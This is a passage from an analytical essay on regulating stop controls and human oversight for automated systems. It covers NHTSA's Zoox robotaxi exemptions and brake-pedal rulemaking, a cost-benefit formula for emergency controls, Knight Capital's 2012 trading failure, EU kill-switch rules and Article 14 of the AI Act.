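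In June 2025 Zoox applied for an exemption to run its vehicles as a demonstration. Its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) maintained that the company had certified the vehicles in good faith. NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4 and closed the investigation the same day. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards.

### The conditions of 2025

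The permission came from a part of the law that allows exemptions for research and demonstrations. NHTSA used it only for imports until April 2025, when it opened the program to domestic vehicles. Before then, American manufacturers had a harder time getting test cars on the road than companies that built theirs abroad. By the end of 2025, the agency had exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles.

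NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions in its letter to Zoox. The company could not keep any fares, could not drive in heavy rain or fog, and had to stay below 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas. It could operate no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency to discuss it.

Two of the conditions required staff to be available to do what a person in the cabin would otherwise have done. Condition 7 allowed the vehicles to operate only while an attentive, trained remote assistant was on duty and "prepared to initiate each Vehicle to stop, remain stopped, or pull over". Condition 10 required staff who could travel to any vehicle at any time and had "a means to take control of the Vehicle" and move it to a safe place. They could drive it remotely for this purpose, but Zoox could not use remote driving for ordinary trips.

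Condition 7 would rarely prevent a collision, because a remote assistant can seldom react in time, as the Cruise crash showed. The condition required "a" trained assistant for all the vehicles, so on a literal reading one person could have been responsible for 50. NHTSA set more specific limits on remote operations but blacked them out in the published letter because Zoox considered them confidential. Without knowing how many vehicles each person watches or how long a command takes to arrive, outsiders cannot estimate *p*, the share of dangerous situations in which the human acts in time.

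The words "remain stopped" are more promising, since Koopman thought the Cruise car should have needed a person's permission to move again. But the published conditions did not require Zoox's vehicles to wait for permission. If the software decides to pull over a fraction of a second after a collision, as Cruise's did, the assistant will be too late to hold the vehicle in place.

Condition 10 probably works better, because staff sent to a stranded vehicle have time to act. It also guarantees that someone can drive a stalled car out of the way of a fire engine, which federal standards never did, since a brake pedal alone is not enough to drive a car.

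The reporting conditions would have produced better evidence than California's rules. Zoox had to tell NHTSA whenever a vehicle stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. That requirement would have covered many of the Waymo cars that stalled in the San Francisco power cut, even if nobody came to retrieve them. Monthly reports also had to include every unplanned answer from a remote assistant, every attempt to reach a minimal risk condition and every loss of connection lasting more than 15 seconds. These figures show how often the vehicles received unplanned remote help, but a danger that neither the software nor the assistant detected would appear only if it led to a crash or another reportable event.

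### The commercial exemption and the fleet stop

Zoox applied for a broader exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the first. According to the summary in Federal Register (2026), Zoox explained that the robotaxi has no brake pedal because no human will ever drive it. NHTSA asked for comments in March 2026 and announced its approval on July 30.

The exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and covers parts of eight standards, according to NHTSA's official notice (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It may also now charge for rides, Tolomia (2026) reported in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*. A separate rule issued at the same time allowed an exemption to cover vehicles built before it was granted, so Zoox did not have to replace its existing fleet.

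NHTSA granted the exemption because it found the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. According to Carrier Management (2026), NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison told reporters that Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. NHTSA was satisfied with the brakes and chose to address its remaining questions about the software that applies them by supervising the vehicles after they were in service.

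NHTSA does this through a document called an Operational Authorization. The exemption's one permanent condition subjects the vehicles to continuing oversight. The authorization sets the detailed terms, such as where and when the vehicles may drive, and NHTSA can revise it by letter without repeating the full exemption procedure. A company might begin with slow trips in one district and later get permission for faster roads. NHTSA can also tighten the terms if the vehicles perform badly.

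This is a sensible way to regulate software that changes every few weeks. NHTSA used to attach conditions to such exemptions only rarely, and those conditions stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. However, the new method puts much of the decision's substance into letters. NHTSA has promised to publish them, but the public can comment only on the exemption.

According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the terms include a "kill switch" requirement, under which NHTSA may order all the vehicles to cease operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk. Zoox would have to carry out the order. The firm's summary does not specify how quickly the vehicles must stop or where they should go. The abstract of the official notice refers only to an "enhanced oversight condition".

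NHTSA could already suspend or revoke the 2025 permission at its discretion, so the power to halt the fleet was not entirely new. A fleet stop is still worth having, because it can be much faster than a recall. To take invented figures, suppose that 2,500 robotaxis each drive 100 miles a day and that a software fault causes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles. The fleet would then make

*2,500 × 100 ÷ 100,000 = 2.5 dangerous mistakes a day.*

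That comes to about 300 over four months, the shortest time NHTSA's defect investigations usually take. An order on the second day would prevent almost all of them. With the 105 vehicles Zoox had in July, the same fault would appear about once every ten days, so an order would prevent fewer, and the pattern would take longer to see.

The agency can issue the order only if it learns about the fault, and California's DMV was delayed after the Cruise crash because it lacked information. The 2025 letter required Zoox to report any crash within one business day and to supply video of the whole event as soon as practicable. According to Baker Donelson, the 2026 terms also require crash data and video by fixed deadlines. Such a rule would probably have done more to stop Cruise's cars quickly than an additional legal power to stop them.

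It also depends on the company being able to reach every vehicle. Zoox told NHTSA in both 2022 and 2025 that it would own the whole fleet and keep it under "direct control at all times", so it could resolve any safety concern swiftly. This is Zoox's own account of its abilities, but Waymo did park its fleet during the power cut. If NHTSA's order made Zoox's vehicles halt in their lanes, as Baidu's did in Wuhan, the stop could cause crashes. NHTSA would learn more from a drill with a few dozen vehicles at a quiet hour than from the wording of the condition.

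### Why the pedal goes and the stopping distance stays

An exemption excuses one company from safety standards for two years. In 2026 NHTSA also proposed changing five of the standards for every car without manual driving controls.

| Standard | What it requires now | Zoox needs an exemption | NHTSA's plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102 | A display of the gear | No | Proposed change |
| Nos. 103 and 104 | Defrosting and wiping of the windshield | Yes | Proposed change |
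| No. 108 | Lamps and their controls | Yes | Change intended |
| No. 110 | A tire placard on the driver's side | No | Proposed change |
| No. 111 | Mirrors and a rear view for the driver | Yes | Change intended |
| No. 135 | A foot brake and a hand or foot parking brake | Yes | Proposed change |
| Nos. 201 and 208 | Crash protection, including rules on sun visors and warning labels | Yes | Change intended |
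| No. 205 | Particular types of glass | Yes | Not on the list |

Some of these changes are trivial. Because a car without a driver has no driver's side, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 110* (2026) would put the placard on the left. The agency accepted comments on the proposal for 30 days, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026).

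Zoox's vehicle doesn't need windshield wipers, because no passenger has to see the road. But Zoox acknowledged that the vehicle's sensors must be clear of water and debris to work, and the windshield standards do not cover sensors. The danger that wipers were meant to prevent therefore remains, and a future performance standard will have to address it.

The brake proposal, published on June 26, 2026, would require a foot brake and a hand or foot parking brake only in vehicles with manual driving controls. The braking standard has always combined these requirements with limits on stopping distance, which would stay the same for every vehicle. NHTSA calls the stopping distance the standard's "primary safety purpose", because a pedestrian in the road is equally safe whether a person or a computer applies the brakes.

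NHTSA then had to decide when to start measuring stopping distance in cars without a brake pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the measurement starts in an ordinary car when the driver's foot applies force to the pedal, and would start in a car without one when the software sends an electronic command to brake. NHTSA considers the two equivalent. They are equivalent for testing brakes, because both exclude the time it takes to recognise a danger.

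The Tempe crash shows how much that leaves out. The Volvo could stop from 40 mph in about 58 feet, but Uber's one-second pause would have added another 58.7. The distance from recognising the emergency to stopping would therefore be

*58.7 + 58 ≈ 117 feet,*

but a test that began with the command would record only 58. Uber's car could have passed with the pause still in its software.

The existing standard has the same gap, because it does not measure how quickly a human driver reacts. States fill that gap imperfectly by licensing drivers and punishing careless ones, but there is no federal driving test for software. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA acknowledges the difference, explaining that the change ensures cars can "physically stop when commanded" while separate requirements for real driving are still in development.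 The agency first asked for advice on how to measure such performance in December 2020, and the consortium it announced in July 2026 is due to work for three years. Unless NHTSA waits for the results, it could drop the pedal requirement well before it has a standard for when software should brake.

The proposal would also require systems on board the vehicle to operate the brakes, and would prohibit designs in which only an outside signal could apply them. A remote assistant could still ask a car to stop, but the car would be able to brake without a connection. The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, though it would still have to hold the vehicle mechanically for five minutes on a 20 percent slope.

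The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA had suggested much the same to Google in 2016 for another warning light.

However, the agency is "taking no position at this time" on passengers' own ability to stop the car, and would rely on its power to order recalls if a company's arrangement proved unsafe. An American robotaxi could therefore legally have no stop button, although a company might well provide one. The EU and Germany both require some way for passengers to stop the car.

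### The objections to dropping the pedal

Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes the start of a rulemaking, although its headline suggests a final decision. Until NHTSA issues a final rule, the foot-brake requirement applies to any car without an exemption, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA (2026) extended the comment deadline from July 27 to August 26 after a law firm asked for more time.

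On the last day, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members license drivers and enforce vehicle law in the United States and Canada, asked NHTSA to keep requiring manual brakes. AAMVA (2026) argued that passengers need them in an emergency and that police and firefighters have long relied on human controls to handle vehicles safely. It also wanted NHTSA to settle how a passenger's stop control should work with the car's own brakes before dropping any requirement.

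The second request is hard to fault. If a passenger presses a stop button while the software is swerving round a cyclist, someone must have decided in advance which takes priority, and companies could easily decide differently. A common rule would also let people learn one way to stop any robotaxi. NHTSA's preference for waiting may encourage better designs, but the agency would usually use its power over defects only after a poor design had caused trouble.

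The argument about emergency crews supports a different requirement from the one AAMVA wants to keep. A firefighter needs to hold a stopped car still or move it out of the way. A brake pedal helps hold the car still, but moving it takes steering and power, and the federal standards require neither a wheel nor an accelerator. Condition 10 of Zoox's 2025 exemption, which required staff with a means of moving the vehicle, comes closer to what emergency crews need. The crews might reasonably ask for their own control, since waiting for the company's staff takes time.

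Crowell & Moring's lawyers repeat Google's old warning that a passenger might misuse a pedal. AAMVA's letter gives no figures for how often a passenger's brake would prevent a crash, and the lawyers' account of the proposal gives none for how often it would cause one. NHTSA told Google in 2016 that it had not shown a pedal would never be needed. The agency has since changed its mind on the grounds that the car can stop quickly, which Google could also have shown in 2016. The better reason for dropping the pedal is that few people riding in the back of a taxi, or facing backwards in a Zoox, would be watching the road with a foot ready. That makes *p* very low, as it was even for Google's commuters in the driver's seat.

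### What happens to the conditions

NHTSA expects that once it has updated all the standards, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". That would spare manufacturers a slow procedure, but exemptions also allow NHTSA to require remote assistants, monthly reports and compliance with orders to stop a fleet. New cars that meet the amended standards would need no exemption, so these requirements would not apply to them unless the agency wrote them into a rule. NHTSA would keep its general power to investigate defects and order recalls.

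Waymo's cars already need no exemption, because they have steering wheels and pedals and comply with the standards. The terms NHTSA wrote for Zoox therefore don't apply to Waymo's much larger fleet, which has the same kinds of software faults and the same reliance on remote staff. Having a steering wheel that no one sits behind seems a poor reason for lighter supervision.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a broader, voluntary program, AV STEP, in which companies would have reported on their automated vehicles and disclosed information to the public in return for a possible exemption. It withdrew AV STEP on June 26, 2026, the day it published the brake proposal. Industry groups had objected that the burden of reporting would outweigh the program's benefits, and NHTSA concluded that few companies would join. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, had asked the agency to make the program compulsory.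 If a voluntary program offered companies too little reason to join, that was as much an argument for making it compulsory as for abandoning it.

Tesla's Cybercab will test how much these conditions matter. According to Carrier Management, Tesla designed the two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals and was producing it by July 2026, but had not said how it would win approval. NHTSA interprets the current braking standard as requiring a foot brake, so the car cannot comply if it lacks one. An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 of these cars a year, while the company builds more than a million cars annually. Tesla could instead certify the car under its own interpretation of the rules, as Zoox did, or wait for regulators to remove the pedal requirement.

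Ownership would also matter. Zoox is not allowed to sell its exempted vehicles to the public, so one company is responsible for them all and can send someone to retrieve one. If Tesla sold Cybercabs to private buyers under the amended standards, no federal standard would require anyone to be on duty to stop a car remotely or come and move it. A state such as California could still require this before letting the car carry passengers without a driver.

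## When a required control made vehicles safer: a test drawn from the record

Google's test drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to prevent collisions, but people commuting in its cars had the same controls and stopped watching the road. Whether a required control makes a car safer therefore depends on more than the equipment. The cases from 2012 to 2026 suggest six conditions for a control to improve safety. A particular person must hold the control, be able to notice the danger and have time to act. The control must work when the system has failed, stopping must be safer than continuing, and wrongful use must cause less harm than the control prevents.

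### Six conditions

German law makes a particular person, the technical supervisor, responsible for deactivating a driverless car. Too few of these cars are on German roads to show whether this helps, but there is good reason to give someone the job. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders had no duty to stop the escalator, and they passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped it, and McCluskey died ten days later.

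The person given the job also needs to see the danger coming. Vasquez, the operator in Tempe, was looking down. People who do notice a problem may also hesitate. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) reports that people tend to avoid emergency stop buttons because stopping can be costly and restarting slow. It proposes a button that briefly interrupts the system, which then resumes after a preset time. This would probably make people more willing to intervene, but automatic resumption would be dangerous after a collision. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian when it started moving again by itself.

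If that car had needed permission to move, Cruise's remote staff would have had time to look first. So the time available depends on the system's design as well as on how fast people react.

A control that normally works can fail in the emergency it is meant for. The San Francisco power cut left Waymo's cars needing help and also disrupted the mobile networks that connected them to it. AAMVA's *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026) raise a similar concern about removing manual brakes, especially "during times of inoperability". A pedal mechanically linked to the brakes has the advantage of needing no network connection.

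In Wuhan, Baidu's cars stopped as designed and caused several rear-end collisions. A stop helps only if the stationary car puts people in less danger than the moving one would.

People will also use a control when they shouldn't, either deliberately, like the activists who immobilised driverless cars with traffic cones, or by mistake. Perez notes that even an escalator's stop button can injure riders if someone presses it without cause, because the escalator stops immediately.

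### The conditions as a formula

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which covers machinery, defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. The six conditions fit into a formula of the same kind:

*net benefit = N × d × t × w × (harm if it continues − harm if stopped) − M × C*

*N* is the number of dangerous events, *d* is the chance that the holder notices one, *t* is the chance that the holder then acts in time, and *w* is the chance that the control then works. *M* is the number of wrongful uses, mistaken or malicious, and *C* is the average harm each one causes. The simpler formula used so far combined *d*, *t* and *w* into *p*, and its *C* covered all the harm that a control adds.

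Because the three chances multiply, two high chances cannot make up for a very low third. Someone who notices every danger but has time to act in only one case in 50 can help in at most 2 percent of cases. A regulator also has to estimate each chance specifically for emergencies, when it may be much lower than usual.

*t* also reflects whether a particular person holds the control, so this has no separate letter. If no one in particular holds it, *t* falls, because each person who notices the danger may leave it to someone else.

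The formula also treats *N* as fixed, which may be wrong. If a required control leads designers to make their software less safe, as may have happened at Uber, the harm from the additional dangerous events counts against the requirement.

### A cabin brake and a fleet stop

All the numbers in the following examples are invented, and one unit of harm is an average crash. Suppose that a fleet of robotaxis gets into 100 dangerous situations a year with a passenger who could reach a brake pedal. Passengers notice half of the dangers and have time to brake in a tenth of those cases, and the brake works 95 percent of the time. Passengers also brake wrongly 20 times a year, and each mistake does 0.3 units of harm. The net benefit is

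*100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 1 − 20 × 0.3 = 4.75 − 6 = −1.25.*

The brake prevents nearly five crashes a year but makes the fleet slightly more dangerous overall. If it makes passengers feel safer, requiring it is safety theater, even though it saves a few of them.

Now suppose that a software defect would cause 100 crashes before engineers corrected it. After the fifth, someone orders a fleet stop, which prevents 90 percent of the remaining 95. Two other orders turn out to be false alarms, and each does as much harm as ten crashes, because it strands passengers and blocks roads across a city. Here 0.9 stands for *d*, *t* and *w* multiplied together, so the net benefit is

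*95 × 0.9 × 1 − 2 × 10 = 85.5 − 20 = 65.5.*

The fleet stop does better mainly because whoever orders it may have hours or days before the next crash, while a passenger has only seconds. It does not protect the victims of the first five crashes, so it cannot replace software that brakes for a pedestrian.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far each result depends on the numbers.

| Control | Changed assumption | Net benefit |
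|---|---|---|
| Cabin brake | None | −1.25 |
| Cabin brake | It always works | −1 |
| Cabin brake | Passengers act in time twice as often | 3.5 |
| Cabin brake | Passengers brake wrongly half as often | 1.75 |
| Fleet stop | None | 65.5 |
| Fleet stop | It prevents only half of the repeats | 27.5 |
| Fleet stop | The order comes after the 50th crash | 25 |
| Fleet stop | False alarms do four times the harm | 5.5 |

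The cabin brake would break even if passengers had time to act in about 13 percent of the cases they noticed, instead of 10 percent, so the result of −1.25 does not prove that brake pedals are harmful. A more reliable brake would barely help, because the main problem is lack of time.

The fleet stop remains worthwhile under every change in the table, but only if the order comes early enough. With the original figures, its benefit disappears if the order comes after about the 77th crash. Acting after five events is not unrealistic, since Zoox recalled its whole fleet after a single robotaxi had trouble in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. But Zoox was updating its own software, and a regulator might wait longer. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw Zoox's exemption if it saw "major safety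 issues" (Aletihad, 2026), which leaves much room for argument about when to act.

### Green's critique and other published criteria

Legislators often require human oversight without checking whether people can provide it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 rest on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that most of the research contradicts it.

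Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, but their overrides typically made outcomes worse. Explaining how an algorithm reached its result did not reliably help, and sometimes led people to trust it more when it was wrong.

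Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help, because they give a false sense of security. An agency may then adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to improve or reject. He thinks the agency should fix or stop using an algorithm so unreliable that people must frequently overrule it. Uber could have applied the same reasoning to software that needed an operator to watch for jaywalkers.

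His evidence comes mostly from officials weighing a recommendation, who usually have more time to respond than a driver does. The results are not all bad, since child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Still, his evidence gives regulators good reason to expect a low *d* when someone has to spot a machine's mistakes, even without the pressure of traffic.

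Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a more detailed account of what the person needs: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A broken stop button provides only a "pseudo-option", so *w* in the formula is zero. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. In their example, a person overseeing autonomous vehicles lacks it because the job is so dull that their mind wanders. Better job design might help, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work more motivating.

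These criteria describe the overseer and the means available, but they don't directly compare the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing. A knowledgeable supervisor with a working stop button would still have needed a safe place to put Baidu's cars. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) comes closer to the formula because it includes reducing the risks introduced by human intervention in its account of effective oversight.

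The text of a law is easier to grade. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies partly on whether the ways to override or shut down an AI system are clearly defined and easy to reach. Both criteria are reasonable, but the controls in Uber's test car were also clearly defined and easy to reach. A law could score well on these criteria and still leave *d* or *t* close to zero.

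European regulators have begun to consider whether the person overseeing an AI system can change its output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on its AI Act, a company cannot keep a system out of the law's high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn the system's output.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The examples use invented figures because most of the real ones are missing. More fundamentally, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that there is no "ground truth" for what counts as safe enough. The effectiveness of oversight also depends on how technical, individual and contextual factors interact, so a figure measured for one fleet may not hold for another.

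But a regulator can often decide without exact figures. In the cabin-brake example, the regulator only has to judge whether passengers would act in time in more than about 13 percent of the cases they noticed. An alert test driver would probably exceed that rate, but someone facing backwards in a Zoox probably would not.

Some of the figures are also fairly cheap to obtain. Green recommends testing human oversight on ordinary people in a laboratory, then on the practitioners who will do the job, and monitoring it once it is in use. A regulator could put passengers in a simulator with a brake pedal, simulate dangers and harmless surprises, and count the useful and mistaken stops. That would supply the evidence about passengers that Google's 2015 letter lacked.

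Rare disasters are much harder to handle. If a control might prevent a once-in-a-decade event that does a thousand times the usual harm, crash records will not provide a reliable *N*, and the result will depend largely on a guess. Drills can still show whether the control works and how long it takes to use, and a control that fails them would be a poor defence however large the disaster.

Until the evidence exists, someone must bear the burden of proof. Green would assume that human oversight is ineffective unless the agency proposing it can show otherwise. Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary in 2016, said that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers", Consumer Watchdog reported. These positions are compatible, because a company should have to show that its software is safe without counting on help that people may not give, and whoever wants a mandatory control should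 have to show that it helps. In the dispute over brake pedals, AAMVA has not shown that requiring them helps, and manufacturers have no federal safety standard for automated driving systems to meet. NHTSA expects to develop the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration, Aletihad reported.

### Controls worth having for other reasons

There are reasons besides safety to want a control. Sterz and colleagues mention trust, human autonomy and accountability as possible aims of oversight, and a formula based only on harm omits them.

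The case for consent is strong, but it supports a different control from the brake pedal. Keep the invented fleet with its 100 dangers and 20 wrongful uses, and replace the pedal with a button that makes the car pull over. Suppose that the button is fast enough in only 2 percent of the cases passengers notice, and that each wrongful use does 0.05 units of harm. The result is

*100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0.95 − 1 = −0.05.*

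The button makes almost no difference to safety, but it lets a passenger who is ill, frightened or going to the wrong place get out. That seems a good enough reason to require one. The button does nothing for pedestrians, who never agreed to share the road with the car and can consent only through public decisions. Green proposes that the public or an elected body approve a government algorithm before an agency uses it. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

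Accountability is a weaker reason to require a control that its holder cannot use effectively. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that an overseer is effective if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If they are right, a well-meaning person who could not have noticed the danger or acted in time is also the wrong person to blame.

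Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the people who investigated the case, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Those people could have been more careful, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use. A law can make a company liable for its vehicles without putting a person in a position to be blamed for the system's errors, as Germany does by holding the vehicle's keeper liable.

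The best argument for a control that does nothing is public trust. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, a brake pedal that persuades nervous people to ride in them could save lives even if no one ever pressed it. But that benefit could disappear after a widely reported crash in which the pedal proved useless, and a pull-over button might reassure people nearly as well while also working as described. Legislators who still preferred the pedal in the first example would accept harm equal to 1.25 additional crashes a year in exchange for reassurance, and they should say so when they propose it.

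## 2010–2025: the first laws requiring a way to stop software

Stock-market regulators had to deal with runaway software before car regulators did. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders straight to an exchange. Less than two years later, a broker subject to the rule lost more than $460 million because its staff took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program.

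### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to an update that Knight began installing on the router's eight servers in late July 2012.

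Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On August 1 the seven updated servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the reused setting switched on Power Peg. The function had originally stopped sending orders once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the function. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

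Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned an error called "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees noticed a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

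Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted fix was to go back to the previous version, often a sensible response to a bad update, so they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the previous version contained the faulty Power Peg code, which new orders now activated on those servers too.

The operator in Tempe had a few seconds to prevent a death, while Knight's staff had most of an hour. They had noticed that something was wrong and could presumably have disconnected the router. What they lacked was an instruction to do so. The SEC found that Knight needed "clear guidance" for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Averaged over the 45 minutes, the loss was

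*$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10 million a minute,*

so if losses grew evenly, disconnecting after five minutes and diagnosing the fault afterwards would have saved about $400 million.

### What the market access rule required

The rule requires a broker to have controls that automatically block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would put the broker over a preset financial limit. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule does not require a stop button.

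That was probably the right priority. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions came to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. If they built up evenly, they grew by

*$6,650 million ÷ 2,700 ≈ $2.5 million a second.*

An automatic limit could have stopped the router within about a second, far faster than any employee could have. Knight already had such a shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

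Knight had nevertheless concluded that it complied with the rule. Its compliance review mainly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected the system involved but did not look for similar weaknesses in others.

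Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule's requirement was sensible, but nobody outside Knight tested whether the firm met it until after the loss.

### Europe's kill functionality

Since January 3, 2018, EU rules have required a control closer to a stop button. Article 12 of the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, reproduced in *Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. This information would have helped Knight's staff, who could see the positions but not their source, and it lets a firm stop one faulty program while the others keep trading.

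The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was asked whether this meant a single button for the whole firm. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) answered that a firm may combine switches and procedures, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all its orders. ESMA also suggested procedures for withdrawing orders gradually, because withdrawing them all at once might disrupt the market.

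The power to cancel orders covers only unfilled ones. It could not have reversed Knight's 4 million trades. Cancelling orders does not stop a faulty program from sending more, so a firm in Knight's position would also have to disconnect the program.

Exchanges must also have their own kill function. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, in the copy published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, lists three cases for using it: when a firm asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. The exchange can therefore delete a firm's orders when the firm's own control has failed, a backup that the remote operators of a disconnected robotaxi do not have.

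The articles that create these functions in the two regulations do not require firms to publish how often they use them, and ESMA's answer gives no figures. The Knight case is good evidence that a firm needs a quick way to stop trading, but it does not show how well the European version works in an emergency.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and migration. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to take, or do both.

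Several clauses require the provider to enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer a matching duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because someone who fears being punished for stopping a system may hesitate until it is too late.

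The clause on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is weaker because it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency. A provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, but overseers who know about the bias may still fail to resist it.

Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement by law for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate. The waiver could cover the kind of police work in which a false match led to the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

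Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Baidu's cars in Wuhan halted but did not reach a safe state. The article does not define the term, which is reasonable because safe states differ between systems. A hiring tool can leave applications waiting, while a system running a chemical plant may have to keep the cooling pumps on. Someone therefore has to work out the safe state for each system in advance. Knight's staff tried to work it out during the emergency and chose wrongly.

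All these powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers will have some room to argue about what their systems need. Article 26 goes further than stopping a single operation. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of these duties had taken effect by early December 2026. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the package came into force on July 27. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027, as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The duties start on August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Some systems already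 on the market also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Whether overseers correct the AI's mistakes

Experiments give little reason to expect Article 14's overseers to catch most errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the experiment that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

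HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from an American experiment with 528 people. Participants chose between equally qualified applicants of different races. They selected white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preferences, and when it was severely biased, their decisions were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

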